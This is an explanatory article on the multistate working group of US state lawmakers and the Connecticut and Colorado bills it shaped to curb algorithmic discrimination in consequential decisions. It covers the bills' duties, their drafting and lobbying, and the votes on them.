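# The multistate AI lawmakers' working group and the Connecticut and Colorado AI bills

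## The working group: how state lawmakers came to draft AI bills together

The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group was a bipartisan group of American state lawmakers who began meeting in September 2023 to learn about artificial intelligence and agree on common terms for laws about it. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, led the group, and Robert Rodriguez, a Democratic state senator from Colorado, was a member. In 2024 they sponsored bills in their own legislatures that developed from a shared draft. Colorado enacted its bill that May, but Connecticut's did not pass. Colorado then delayed its law and replaced it in 2026, before it took effect.

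Both bills dealt with software that helps make decisions about people, and they share a few terms. A *developer* is the business that builds an AI system or substantially modifies it, and a *deployer* is the business that uses it. If a company writes a program for ranking job applicants and a hospital uses it to hire nurses, the company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. A *consequential decision* is one that has a legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person can get such things as a job, a loan, a home or insurance, or on what terms. Colorado's list also included education, health care, legal services and essential government services, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. *Algorithmic discrimination* is unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group, such as people of a particular race or age, that results from the use of an AI system.

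### From privacy bills to AI bills

Congress had passed no general law on AI or privacy. Its last major data privacy law, from 1998, protects only children online. States had filled the gap on privacy with their own laws. *U.S. privacy outlook for 2025* (Tene and Klosek, 2025) put the number of states with such laws at 20 and rising. A company doing business nationwide could therefore face 20 sets of definitions and duties. In Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*, Maroney said lawmakers had heard "loud and clear" that the technology industry disliked such a patchwork.

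Maroney helped write Connecticut's 2022 privacy act. While working on that bill, he began talking to Rodriguez, who was working on Colorado's. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, a trade body, traced the AI group back to those conversations (IAPP, 2023). Maroney told the association's conference that legislators tend to get stuck in a "state silo" and do not know what their counterparts elsewhere are drafting. He had wanted to compare expertise with other states, as well as how they got their bills passed and made sure that companies could comply.

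Connecticut passed his first AI bill, Senate Bill 1103, in 2023, but its ambitious original rules had mostly been reduced to duties for state agencies, and it left private businesses largely alone. That May he told Pluribus News that he planned to convene lawmakers from other states. More than 60 of them, from over half the states, began meeting in September. By late 2023 he counted about 100 lawmakers and staff from almost 30 states, meeting every two weeks. On October 21, 2024, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) announced that the group had over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states.

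The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank funded by corporations and foundations, convened the group and handled its administration.

### Briefings, closed sessions and an open letter

The group's meetings alternated between open and closed sessions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's web page *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*. Outside experts gave presentations and joined discussions in the open sessions, while the closed sessions were for lawmakers and their staff. Both ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

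A steering committee chose the topics and the agenda, and FPF helped it find speakers. Maroney chaired the committee. Rodriguez was a member, along with eight other legislators and an official from California's privacy regulator. Three of the ten legislators were Republicans: Shelley Hughes of Alaska, Fiona McFarland of Florida and Giovanni Capriglione of Texas.

The speakers represented opposing sides. In late January 2025, while the group was taking comments on new drafts, Bethany Abbate spoke for the software industry's trade association (*Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, 2025). The same week, a lawyer from the privacy group EPIC urged lawmakers to write broad definitions without loopholes and to let individuals sue (EPIC, 2025).

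How far the group went beyond learning is less clear. FPF wrote on the web page that the group did "not aim to advance specific policies, frameworks, or proposals", though individual members might file bills or publish models of their own. But according to NewDEAL Leaders' *State Senator James Maroney Assembles AI Regulation Consortium*, Maroney said that members hoped more than a dozen states would pass bills following the group's guidelines. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) reported that he had created his 2024 bill with the group's help. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* describes a "multi-state framework" offered for lawmakers elsewhere to use. So members wrote a template together and wanted others to adopt it, even if the group never voted to endorse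 one.

The lawmakers said nearly as much in IAPP's *Open letter* (2024), published on December 12. Sixty-two lawmakers from 32 states signed it, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senators Looney, Duff & Maroney Sign onto Multi-State-Authored Artificial Intelligence Op-Ed* (2024). Every legislator on the steering committee except McFarland signed. The signatories wrote that they had been working together since 2022, a date that fits the group's origin in the privacy bills better than it fits the first formal meeting. They wanted strong consumer privacy laws as the basis of AI policy, a right for people to know when AI is making a consequential decision about them, and human oversight of important systems.

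They also promised draft model bills by early January 2025. But they wrote, in the text IAPP published, that a model bill from some members "does not imply endorsement by any other member of the group or steering committee". A Republican from Montana could therefore sign the letter without endorsing anything Maroney later filed.

### The Virginia and Texas bills

Two more members of the steering committee introduced similar bills in their legislatures for the 2025 sessions. Both bills covered what the drafters called *high-risk AI systems*, meaning systems that make consequential decisions or are a substantial factor in making them.

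In Virginia, Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, sponsored HB 2094. The bill would have required deployers to write an impact assessment covering an AI system's purpose, risks and safeguards, and to tell consumers when the system was in use. If a decision went against someone, the deployer would have had to give that person an explanation and a chance to appeal. The state Senate passed the bill by 21 votes to 19 on February 19, 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24. He argued that the state would lose jobs and investment and that the bill would burden small firms without compliance departments most. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had estimated that it would cost developers nearly $30 million. Some consumer groups liked the bill's purpose but complained that it was too lenient. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What's Next*, from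 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the bill exempted 19 further kinds of system by name, along with some loosely worded business activities.

Capriglione promoted his Texas bill, HB 1709, as a "red state model" for AI policy, although it closely resembled the bills in Colorado and Connecticut. On March 14, 2025, after widespread opposition, he introduced a replacement, HB 149, which dropped the heaviest duties. The legislature passed it, and IAPP's *US state AI legislation* reported that Texas became the second state to set up a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test AI products under relaxed rules. Adam Thierer, a researcher at a free-market think tank, said in R Street Institute's *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* that the text had improved but was still excessive regulation.

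### Who was behind the bills?

By then, the similarity between the bills had become a political issue. On January 7, 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball (2025) pointed out in *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* that the sponsors of the Connecticut, Colorado, Virginia and Texas bills all sat on the group's steering committee. FPF's list of members confirms this.

Five weeks later, Ball (2025) argued in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* that FPF's role was in many ways to bring European technology regulation into American statehouses. He found it hard to believe that FPF had been an "entirely neutral facilitator". He wrote that the bills often used identical language, that FPF staff had published broadly supportive articles about them, and that legislators had publicly thanked the staff. He added that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced such a bill.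 That looks like an overstatement, because his list of states considering similar bills that year omits Alaska, Florida and Minnesota, the home states of four of the committee's ten legislators. Ball conceded that it was impossible to say who had led the drafting.

On January 24, Thierer had challenged FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media about FPF's role. In March he wrote for the R Street Institute that the working group had "pushed" a series of "copycat" bills across the states. The copying is clear. The record also shows individual members, chiefly Maroney, pushing the bills, which is close to what Thierer described but is not a campaign by 200 legislators.

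Critics also criticized FPF's funding. In a February 2025 opinion piece for Fox News, the investor Joe Lonsdale wrote that federal agencies had committed nearly $5 million to FPF over three budget years and that nonprofits like it were "busy drafting state bills". His only evidence for the drafting claim was the sponsors' connections to FPF and the similarity of the bills' texts.

Polonetsky answered the critics in a February 25 statement for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). He wrote that lawmakers drove the agenda and that FPF had neither sought nor received grant support for the group or for any other work on state legislation. He said more than 90% of FPF's funding came from the private sector, and its government contracts paid for work on data flows across borders and on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers use sensitive data without exposing it. He also denied any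 role in the Texas bill, saying that Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a well-known conservative group.

On April 7, 2025, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky about two grants that the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy had made in February 2024. In its announcement, FPF had described the grants as advancing President Biden's executive order on AI. After President Trump rescinded the order, FPF changed the announcement's title and removed its references to equity. Cruz asked Polonetsky to provide, by April 21, the names of everyone who had worked on the grants or with the working group, along with records of meetings. In a footnote, he described the Virginia, Texas and Colorado measures as "developed with FPF's assistance" but gave no source.

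The evidence on the grants favours FPF. The group had been meeting for five months when the grants arrived, and the science foundation's award was for a research network on "Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing and Analytics". The rewritten announcement gave Cruz fair grounds to be suspicious of how FPF presented its work, but it does not connect the money to state bills. Cruz only raised the link as a question, and FPF denies it, though the denial still rests on FPF's own word.

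FPF's claim to neutrality is weaker, because it helped to find the speakers and had a close tie to the group's chairman, who sponsored one of the main bills. In June 2024 it gave him a seat on the leadership council of its new AI center, beside representatives of Microsoft, Google and Salesforce, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *State Senator James Maroney Joins Leadership Council of Future of Privacy Forum* (2024). This is not evidence that FPF wrote any of the bills, and the question is hard to settle because the sessions were confidential. FPF also declined to name members outside the steering committee, according to Cruz.

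The influence of one company, Workday, is better documented. Workday sells human resources software, including AI tools for hiring, and had written its own model bill. In early 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reported that bills in six states, including Connecticut, contained language closely resembling the model. Maroney told the reporter that he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model. A Workday executive also presented the company's views to the working group on March 1, 2024.

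Workday wanted the rules to apply only where an AI tool was the "controlling factor" in a decision. It argued that a decision is different when an informed person stays in charge and answers for the result. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called this a loophole that "swallows the entire law", since an employer could simply say that a human had decided. Workday's proposal also relied on companies' own impact assessments instead of independent audits, and it gave workers no right to sue. The company had a direct interest in that last point because a rejected job applicant, Derek Mobley, was suing it over alleged discrimination by its hiring software. Workday said his claim was without merit.

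A later computer analysis, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), compared 1,804 state and federal bills with Workday's model, sentence by sentence. It counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten sentences of the model matched it at 80% or better. The results largely agreed with The Record's, but Connecticut's SB 2 fell below the threshold. Both findings may be right. The analysis tested only the latest version of each bill, and Maroney had said in early 2024 that his was still changing, so Workday's wording could have been dropped from earlier drafts. The ten-sentence threshold can also miss a single borrowed definition, even one that decides whom a law covers.

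Workday supported the group as well as particular bills. A news report excerpted in R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work* said that the company had "actively endorsed" the working group's efforts. This fits poorly with the view that the bills were a European or Biden-era import that business had to fight off. Unions drew the opposite conclusion, and *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), from the communications workers' union CWA, still listed the "Workday Bills" as bad legislation. Most likely, legislators controlled their own bills and took text from several sources, including a large vendor's model bill, while FPF ran the meetings and was friendlier to the project than the word "neutral" suggests.

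### FPF's withdrawal and the Princeton forum

Polonetsky's statement of February 25 also ended FPF's part in the group. He wrote that he did not want misperceptions about the group to affect FPF's larger mission. Cruz later wondered whether the real reason was Trump's order to cancel equity-related grants. Both could have been motives, but only the one Polonetsky gave is on record.

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy held the first session of its State AI Policy Forum, for legislators and their staff, on September 26, 2025. Like the earlier working group, the forum had a neutral host, followed the Chatham House Rule, and had a steering committee of legislators to guide the choice of topics. Unlike that group, which any state legislator or official could join, the forum held its sessions by invitation only, and the center was recruiting a council of academic advisers.

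Accounts differ on whether the forum is the old group under a new host. Miller (2025), in *US states narrowing AI regulatory efforts with chatbots in crosshairs*, called it "a continuation" of the working group. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* called it a new group that would give legislators a fresh start. The organisers' announcement, *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025), does not mention the earlier group. The forum is best described as a new body that took over the old one's function. The original group appears to have stopped meeting. Its last known sessions were in January 2025, a month before FPF left.

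## The shared text: what the two bills required and where they differed

### From one draft to two bills

Senators Maroney and Rodriguez, the bills' sponsors, wrote the common draft, and the working group never adopted it as a model law. According to the legal blog Byte Back, they coordinated their drafting after the group had met seven times and sent a first version to interested parties before either legislature convened in 2024.

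Maroney filed SB 2 (2024) in early February and kept changing it. The first full text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is dated February 21. It regulated "automated decision tools" from July 2025, but only those that were a "controlling factor" in a decision, the test Workday favored. Consumer Reports told legislators that businesses could sidestep the definition of such tools. By April 2 the General Assembly had a substitute text that used the term "artificial intelligence system" and defined general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks.

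The bill still contained the controlling-factor test after an amendment on April 17, according to *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) by CBIA, the state's main business lobby. A week later the Senate passed a version that replaced the test with "substantial factor" and set a start date of February 1, 2026. In testimony on a state AI bill that April, Scherer (2024) had urged legislators to drop the "controlling factor" requirement. It is not clear whether objections like his changed Maroney's mind.

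Rodriguez filed SB 24-205 on April 10, and it largely matched SB 2 as it then stood. Colorado legislators soon narrowed the bill. They removed a section on general-purpose models after objections from interested parties, some made at a Senate committee hearing. They also took criminal justice and "an essential good or service" off the list of consequential decisions.

### Which systems the bills covered

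Most of the duties in both bills applied only to high-risk AI systems, so the bills' reach depended heavily on the definition of "substantial factor". The Colorado General Assembly's signed text, *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, defined this as a factor that an AI system generates, that assists in making a consequential decision, and that could alter the outcome. Any AI-generated prediction or recommendation about a person counted if someone used it as a basis for the decision. Connecticut's definition was nearly the same, according to *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024), a summary published by FPF.

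Suppose a recruiter reads a program's ranking of 300 applicants, interviews the top 20 and picks one herself. Her employer could argue under the controlling-factor test that she made the decision. That argument fails under the substantial-factor test, because a different ranking could have led to a different hire.

Ball asked whether filtering résumés with ChatGPT would count, and answered "Maybe!" Under Colorado's definition, it fairly clearly would. In another of his examples, an employer advertises a job on a social media platform whose algorithm shows the advertisement mainly to young people. The algorithm affects who hears about the job, but it is debatable whether that amounts to a decision to give or deny anyone an employment opportunity.

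Colorado excluded systems intended for a "narrow procedural task". It also excluded everyday software, such as spreadsheets, calculators and spell-checkers, unless the software made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. This second exclusion changed little, since such software would rarely have met that test anyway. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, suggested that Rodriguez included it to head off complaints that the bill was too broad.

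Both bills required a business that offered any AI system meant to interact with consumers to tell them they were dealing with AI. This duty applied even if the system was not high-risk. Colorado's bill made an exception where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonable person.

### A hiring tool under both bills

Suppose an employer with 200 staff buys a program for scoring résumés. The program gives low scores to people who graduated long ago, so it rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones. This could be algorithmic discrimination even though neither the vendor nor the employer intended it, because an unlawful impact was enough.

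Both bills required the vendor (the developer) and the employer (the deployer) to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This is less strict than a ban, under which the unlawful result alone would have been a violation. Compliance with a duty of care depends on whether each company took sensible precautions. Rice and colleagues expected Colorado's enforcers to weigh the circumstances and industry standards. The bills also spelled out many of the precautions.

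The vendor must act first, by giving the employer a description of the program's intended uses and known limitations, a summary of the training data, an account of how the vendor tested it for bias, and whatever else the employer needs for an impact assessment. The vendor must also state on its website which kinds of high-risk system it sells and how it manages the risk of discrimination.

Before using the program, the employer needs a risk management policy that sets out who will look for discrimination and how. In Colorado the policy had to be reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The employer also has to write an impact assessment and repeat it every year and after any substantial modification. In a careful assessment, the employer would notice that the program reads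 graduation dates, which reveal age.

Colorado's act did not prescribe a specific test for bias. New York City's hiring law requires specific audits, and critics have said it uses the wrong measures. Rice and colleagues noted that Colorado had avoided this problem by letting companies choose their own methods, but that advocacy groups thought this gave companies too much freedom to declare their own systems fair.

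Before making a decision, the employer must tell applicants that it is using the program and for what purpose. It must also tell them about any right they have under state privacy law to opt out of automated profiling. If the program then rejects a 58-year-old engineer, the employer must give her the main reasons, including how far the program contributed and what data it used. She can correct any wrong data and appeal, with a human reviewer if that is technically feasible. Connecticut's bill gave the employer 45 days to answer such requests.

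Six months later, the employer reviews the program and finds the age gap. In Colorado, it must notify the attorney general within 90 days. If it also sends the vendor a credible report, the vendor has 90 days to warn the attorney general and every other customer known to be using the program. Connecticut's bill would not have made the vendor report to the attorney general, according to Rice and colleagues. Industry groups fought the vendor reporting requirement, arguing that developers are badly placed to discover discrimination by their customers.

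The attorney general may now sue. If the company has met all the requirements, the court assumes that it used reasonable care unless the attorney general shows otherwise. This is called a *rebuttable presumption*. An email showing that a manager noticed the age gap and ignored it might be enough to overcome it.

In Colorado, a company that has broken the rules has an affirmative defense if it proves that it found the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, cured it, and otherwise complies with a recognized risk framework. Connecticut's bill offered a similar defense and, until June 30, 2026, also gave companies 60 days to fix any alleged violation.

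If these defenses failed, the penalties could be large. Colorado's act made a violation a deceptive trade practice, for which state consumer law allows a civil penalty of up to $20,000. If a court counted 50 rejected applicants as 50 violations, the employer could owe up to $1 million, though the court could set a much lower figure.

Job applicants could not sue under either bill, because only the state attorney general could enforce it. In Colorado, they could still bring a claim under existing discrimination law, where neither the presumption nor the affirmative defense would help the employer. In Connecticut, the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities could still act under existing law, and the presumption would not apply there either. Rice and colleagues asked whether a rejected applicant in Colorado could base a civil rights claim on the employer's disclosures, which the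 act did not settle.

### Where the texts differed

The table compares SB 2 (2024), as the Connecticut Senate passed it, with the 2024 Colorado act as signed.

| | Connecticut SB 2 (2024) | 2024 Colorado act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective date | February 1, 2026 | February 1, 2026 |
| Rulemaking | No power for the attorney general to write rules | Attorney general may write rules |
| Time to fix violations | 60 days, until June 30, 2026 | No set period; a cure counts only as part of the affirmative defense |
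| General-purpose models | Developers must mark AI-generated content; a new group studies the models | Section removed before passage |
| Covered decisions | Education, jobs, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services and criminal justice | The same, without criminal justice |
| Small deployers (under 50 full-time staff, no training on own data) | No risk program or impact assessment | No risk program, impact assessment or website statement, if further conditions are met |
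| Deepfakes | Rules on political deepfakes and on fake intimate images | None |
| Workforce | Training programs and other support for AI skills | None |

Connecticut's bill was broader. It covered decisions about sentencing and parole, and LegiScan's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists plans for a "Connecticut Citizens AI Academy" and high-performance computing services. Colorado's narrower act gave its attorney general a larger role. The office would receive reports of discrimination and could decide which risk frameworks would satisfy the law.

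The small-business exemption caused confusion in Connecticut. *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024), from the business lobby CBIA, said that an exempt employer would escape enforcement and all the reporting and notification duties. According to Rice's summary, exempt firms would still have to use reasonable care and provide the consumer notices. Rice's reading is probably the better one, because Colorado's parallel provision works that way.

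CBIA's objection about who would qualify was stronger. A small firm that bought hiring software off the shelf would presumably have to tune it with its own data and could then lose the exemption, and the bill did not define "training". The employer with 200 staff would have been too large for the exemption in either state.

### How much came from the EU AI Act?

Ball argued that bills of this kind imported major parts of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law that sets rules for AI according to risk. As evidence, he compared the act with Virginia's bill. The act lists four kinds of system that it does not count as high-risk, and Virginia's bill listed the same four in almost the same words.

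Colorado's text, which Ball did not print, partly supports him. It has two of the four exemptions, one for a "narrow procedural task" and one for systems that detect "decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns". Both quoted phrases match the EU's text word for word. Rice and colleagues noticed another parallel in Colorado's exception for research and testing before a system goes on the market.

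The sponsors were open about the EU's influence. *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation* (Miller, 2024) reports that Rodriguez summed up their aim at an online discussion in May 2024 as "the EU is doing it, so we can do it". Lawmakers there also said they wanted laws that would work alongside Europe's, so the working group had heard several presentations from EU officials.

In his February 2025 statement for the Future of Privacy Forum, Polonetsky denied that FPF worked to import European-style regulation, and agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not work in the United States. This does not contradict Rodriguez, who was describing the lawmakers' aims rather than FPF's. But the denial is awkward because FPF convened the group that heard the EU officials' presentations.

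The two laws also differ greatly. The EU act bans some uses of AI outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, and it regulates police use of AI. Colorado's act did neither. In the EU's impact assessment, deployers must describe which groups a system will affect, how often they will use it and how people can complain. The assessment covers fundamental rights in general, while Colorado's concentrated on discrimination.

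The central duty in Colorado's act is more American than European. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of American negligence law, and the idea that a neutral practice can discriminate through its effects has a long history in American civil rights law. Ball himself acknowledged that this theory of discrimination was one of the bills' American additions. The division between developers and deployers resembles the one between "controllers" and "processors" of data in the state privacy laws that the two senators had already worked on. The sponsors took their general approach and some exemptions from Europe, but not the whole text.

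### The cost estimate

Ball used the resemblance to estimate what the bills would cost. He cited a study by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, which estimated that complying with the EU act would usually cost a company 5 to 15% of its AI spending, and at most 17%. He thought the true figure could be higher, because the researchers made their estimate before ChatGPT, when they could assume that most AI systems had narrow purposes.

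These percentages are a poor guide to Colorado's law. The two laws impose different duties, and most of Colorado's applied only to high-risk systems. If the employer with 200 staff spent $100,000 a year on AI, with $20,000 going to the résumé program and the rest to tools that make no consequential decisions, 5 to 17% of the whole budget would be $5,000 to $17,000. The same percentages of spending on the résumé program alone would be $1,000 to $3,400.

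The second range could easily be too low, though. Writing a risk policy and an impact assessment takes staff time whether the software costs $20,000 or $2 million, so compliance could cost more than a cheap program is worth. Colorado reduced this problem by letting one assessment cover several similar systems and by accepting assessments a company had written for another law. Ball was right that smaller firms had reason to worry and that compliance would cost something, but the European figures cannot show how much.

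Ball also doubted that the benefits were worth it. He cited a *Washington Post* survey of police departments that found eight false arrests caused by facial recognition, all of which ended with the charges dropped. That example has little bearing on Colorado, whose act did not deal with police use of AI. A more relevant example was a hospital system trained on past spending, which recommended less care for Black patients because less money had been spent on them. Ball called the system poorly designed but thought that testing and existing civil rights law could deal with such cases. Supporters of the bills wanted companies to look for such problems before patients or applicants were harmed, because existing law mostly applies after the harm has occurred.

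### The January 2025 hearing

Consumer groups thought the text required too little of companies. They could raise this objection on January 27, 2025, when the working group held two livestreamed sessions on new drafts. *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum's program for the sessions, listed Capriglione's Texas bill and a "High-Risk AI" framework based on Maroney's and Rodriguez's legislation. A third draft, Maroney's updated Connecticut bill, was also under discussion. Each witness had five minutes, followed by up to ten minutes of questions.

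Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Privacy & AI Update #2* (2025) said that most of the witnesses wanted to weaken the drafts and that the "vast majority" were industry representatives. The program shows a smaller majority, with eight of the 15 speakers coming from companies or trade associations, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Workday. Five represented consumer, labor or digital rights groups, and the other two came from Duke University and the Abundance Institute, a think tank.

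The Consumer Federation of America objected to exemptions and affirmative defenses as too broad. Under the defense, the employer in the hiring example could avoid a penalty if it found the age gap itself, corrected the program and followed the NIST framework, even though the program had already turned people away. Colorado's act did not define "cures", so it was unclear whether the employer would have to reconsider those applicants. Advocates had also criticized the act's protection for trade secrets, fearing that companies would use it to withhold explanations. But the act required a deployer that withheld information to tell the consumer and give a basis for withholding it.

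EPIC asked lawmakers to prohibit algorithmic discrimination outright, which would have replaced the duty of care with a stricter rule. Abbate, speaking for the software industry, called the framework "thoughtful" but asked lawmakers to narrow the definition of "substantial factor" and to limit "algorithmic discrimination" to measurable, demonstrable harm. She also wanted limits on the attorney general's power to demand documents and asked Maroney to drop his rules on labeling AI-generated content, arguing that developers could not control what happened to the content later.

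Some of these requests were compatible with what consumer groups wanted. Clearer definitions would have helped everyone, and Abbate warned that an exemption in the Texas bill for systems with "human oversight" could create loopholes. The right to sue was harder to compromise on. The Consumer Federation and EPIC both asked for one, but the Colorado act had expressly ruled it out. MultiState's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* (2025) counted 11 similar bills in seven states in the first weeks of 2025. Most of the bills left enforcement to attorneys general, but Hawaii's would have let anyone harmed by a violation sue for up to $10,000 per violation, plus punitive damages.

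## Spring 2024: Colorado enacts its bill and Connecticut does not

The Connecticut and Colorado legislatures both had to finish their 2024 sessions by May 8. On April 24, Maroney's bill passed the Connecticut Senate and Rodriguez's bill passed its first committee in Colorado. The table shows both bills' progress through the session, with vote counts from LegiScan and the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

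| Date in 2024 | Connecticut SB 2 | Colorado SB 24-205 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 12 | General Law Committee approves, 22–0 | |
| April 10 | | Rodriguez files the bill |
| April 22 | Judiciary Committee approves, 29–6 | |
| April 24 | Senate passes, 24–12 | Senate Judiciary Committee approves, 3–2 |
| May 3 | | Senate passes, 23–11 |
| May 4 | | House committee approves, 7–4 |
| May 7 | Governor says he would veto | House gives preliminary approval |
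| May 8 | Session ends with no House vote | House passes, 41–22; Senate passes the House version, 28–7 |
| May 17 | | Governor signs |

### Connecticut: the speaker and the governor

Senate Democrats had made SB 2 (2024) a priority, and nobody on the General Law Committee voted against it in March. The main obstacle was its first seven sections, which set rules for private companies. A state working group, separate from the multistate one, had agreed on much of the rest, including job training and penalties for deepfakes. It never agreed on rules for business, according to CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024).

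Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat who had once run a cable television business, had doubts about the same sections. In mid-April the House speaker, Matt Ritter, also a Democrat, warned Maroney that he was unlikely to call a vote unless Maroney dealt with the administration's concerns. Maroney narrowed the bill, but Lamont was still dissatisfied. Senate Democrats passed it anyway on April 24, with every Republican opposed. Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* called the vote a surprise and an unusually public break with the governor.

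Republicans said in the debate that the bill was premature. Senator John Kissel did not want a "nanny state" that questioned every business with 50 or more employees about its software. Senator Saud Anwar, a Democrat and a physician, thought the legislature was already late, because insurers were using algorithms to deny medical claims within a second.

The technology industry was divided. Microsoft and IBM supported the bill, and Maroney said that Google had moved from opposition to neutrality. The Consumer Technology Association, whose 1,000-plus members are mostly small and mid-sized companies, opposed it and told legislators that its obligations "would reach far beyond Connecticut". Large companies can spread compliance costs over more customers, which may explain part of the split, though Google's earlier opposition shows that size alone did not determine a company's position.

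After the Senate vote, Ritter described the House as "stuck between" Maroney and Governor Lamont. Ritter could have quietly held the bill back and spared Lamont from making a veto threat, which the governor disliked doing. Instead, he wanted the administration to say openly, "We would veto the bill."

Lamont did so on May 7, the day before adjournment. *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation* (Lazzaro, 2024) quotes the reasons he gave a local news site. He was not convinced that 50 states should each do "their own thing", or that Connecticut should go first. He feared AI startups would choose Georgia or Texas instead, and he thought the bill was moving too fast after two weeks of heavy rewriting. If Washington would not lead, he said, perhaps the states should, but "as a collective". He preferred a smaller bill against election deepfakes and fake pornography.

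Lamont called for collective action even though Maroney had already spent a year working with legislators from other states, several of whom had joined him at a news conference the week before the Senate vote, according to Newsday (2024). Colorado's House gave its own version of the bill preliminary approval on the evening of May 7. But Lamont had spoken of working "with all the other governors", which a group of legislators could not promise him. Only Colorado was close to passing a matching bill, so even with Lamont's signature, just two states would have been acting together.

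Ritter never called the vote. Maroney told reporters that Connecticut was "losing its chance to lead", and Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat* reported that he planned to return with a "better bill" and a "bigger coalition".

### Colorado: four weeks from filing to passage

Rodriguez, the majority leader of Colorado's Senate, told colleagues at the April 24 committee hearing that he had worked with Connecticut on uniform language that could be the start of a national guideline, according to The Colorado Sun. His amendment that night essentially rewrote the bill and added Connecticut's latest revisions. IAPP reported that he wanted to assure senators that Colorado was not acting alone. He also argued against waiting for others, saying "every year we wait it gets harder to unravel".

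Keeping the two texts aligned caused resentment in Colorado. In AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), a letter to Governor Jared Polis, 16 trade associations and other groups complained that they had often had to read Connecticut's amendments to learn what would change in Colorado a week or two later. They called the attempt to avoid a patchwork of state laws "valiant" but the process confusing. The complaint was reasonable, because the text Coloradans could testify on at their own hearings depended partly on negotiations in another state.

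Michael McReynolds, of the governor's technology office, told the April hearing that Colorado could get "too far ahead or sideways" of coming federal rules. He proposed a task force to write a bill instead. Senator Kevin Van Winkle, a Republican, doubted that 13 days were enough to finish a bill. Rodriguez replied that the state's privacy law had met the same objections, and that legislators would have another year to fix any problems before the AI law took effect. Reports of the hearing gave the law's starting date as October 2025 or January 2026, but the final text set it as February 1, 2026.

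Legislators kept changing the bill until the last day. Besides removing the rules on general-purpose models, they dropped those on AI-generated images. They also removed a provision that gave developers a chance to cure discrimination, according to The Sum & Substance, a Colorado business news site. The Colorado Technology Association objected to another amendment, which let consumers appeal adverse decisions, and warned that people would appeal simply because they disliked the result.

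The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024) lists 17 witnesses before the House committee on May 4. Only one supported the bill, 11 asked for amendments, four opposed it and one was neutral. The opponents included the state AFL-CIO, another labor group and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. Alejandra Beatty of the Boulder Area Labor Council thought the bill relied too much on companies' own audits.

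After Lamont threatened a veto, Rodriguez chose to go ahead without Connecticut rather than drop his bill. In the House on May 8, two Republicans voted for the bill and six Democrats, a mix of moderates and civil-rights advocates, voted against it. When the Senate voted on it again, the bill won five more votes than it had on May 3.

The legislature also passed a companion bill, HB 24-1468, that day, and Polis signed it on June 6. It turned an existing task force on facial recognition into an Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force. IAPP reported that the task force would review the new law and propose changes before it took effect. Critics had wanted a task force instead of regulation. Plural Policy's *Artificial Intelligence & Biometric Technologies* (2024) puts the task force's membership at 26, the figure in the summary of the act as passed. Early news coverage put it at 17.

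### Polis's signing letter

Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies in the 1990s, had taken no public position on SB 24-205 while the legislature debated it. On May 7, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged him to veto the bill, calling it rushed, and the Consumer Technology Association also wanted him to reject it. But according to The Colorado Sun (2024), Polis had told reporters earlier in May that he was comfortable with the bill because the delay would leave "ample time" for improvements.

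He signed it on May 17 "with reservations", which he explained in a letter to legislators. One was that the act created a "complex compliance regime" for every developer and deployer in Colorado, with only narrow exceptions for small deployers. He worried that it could hurt an industry that was producing important new technology in the state.

Polis also objected to liability without intent. He wrote that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, but this one was "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". Kiowa County Press' *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* quotes his request that legislators reexamine the idea before 2026.

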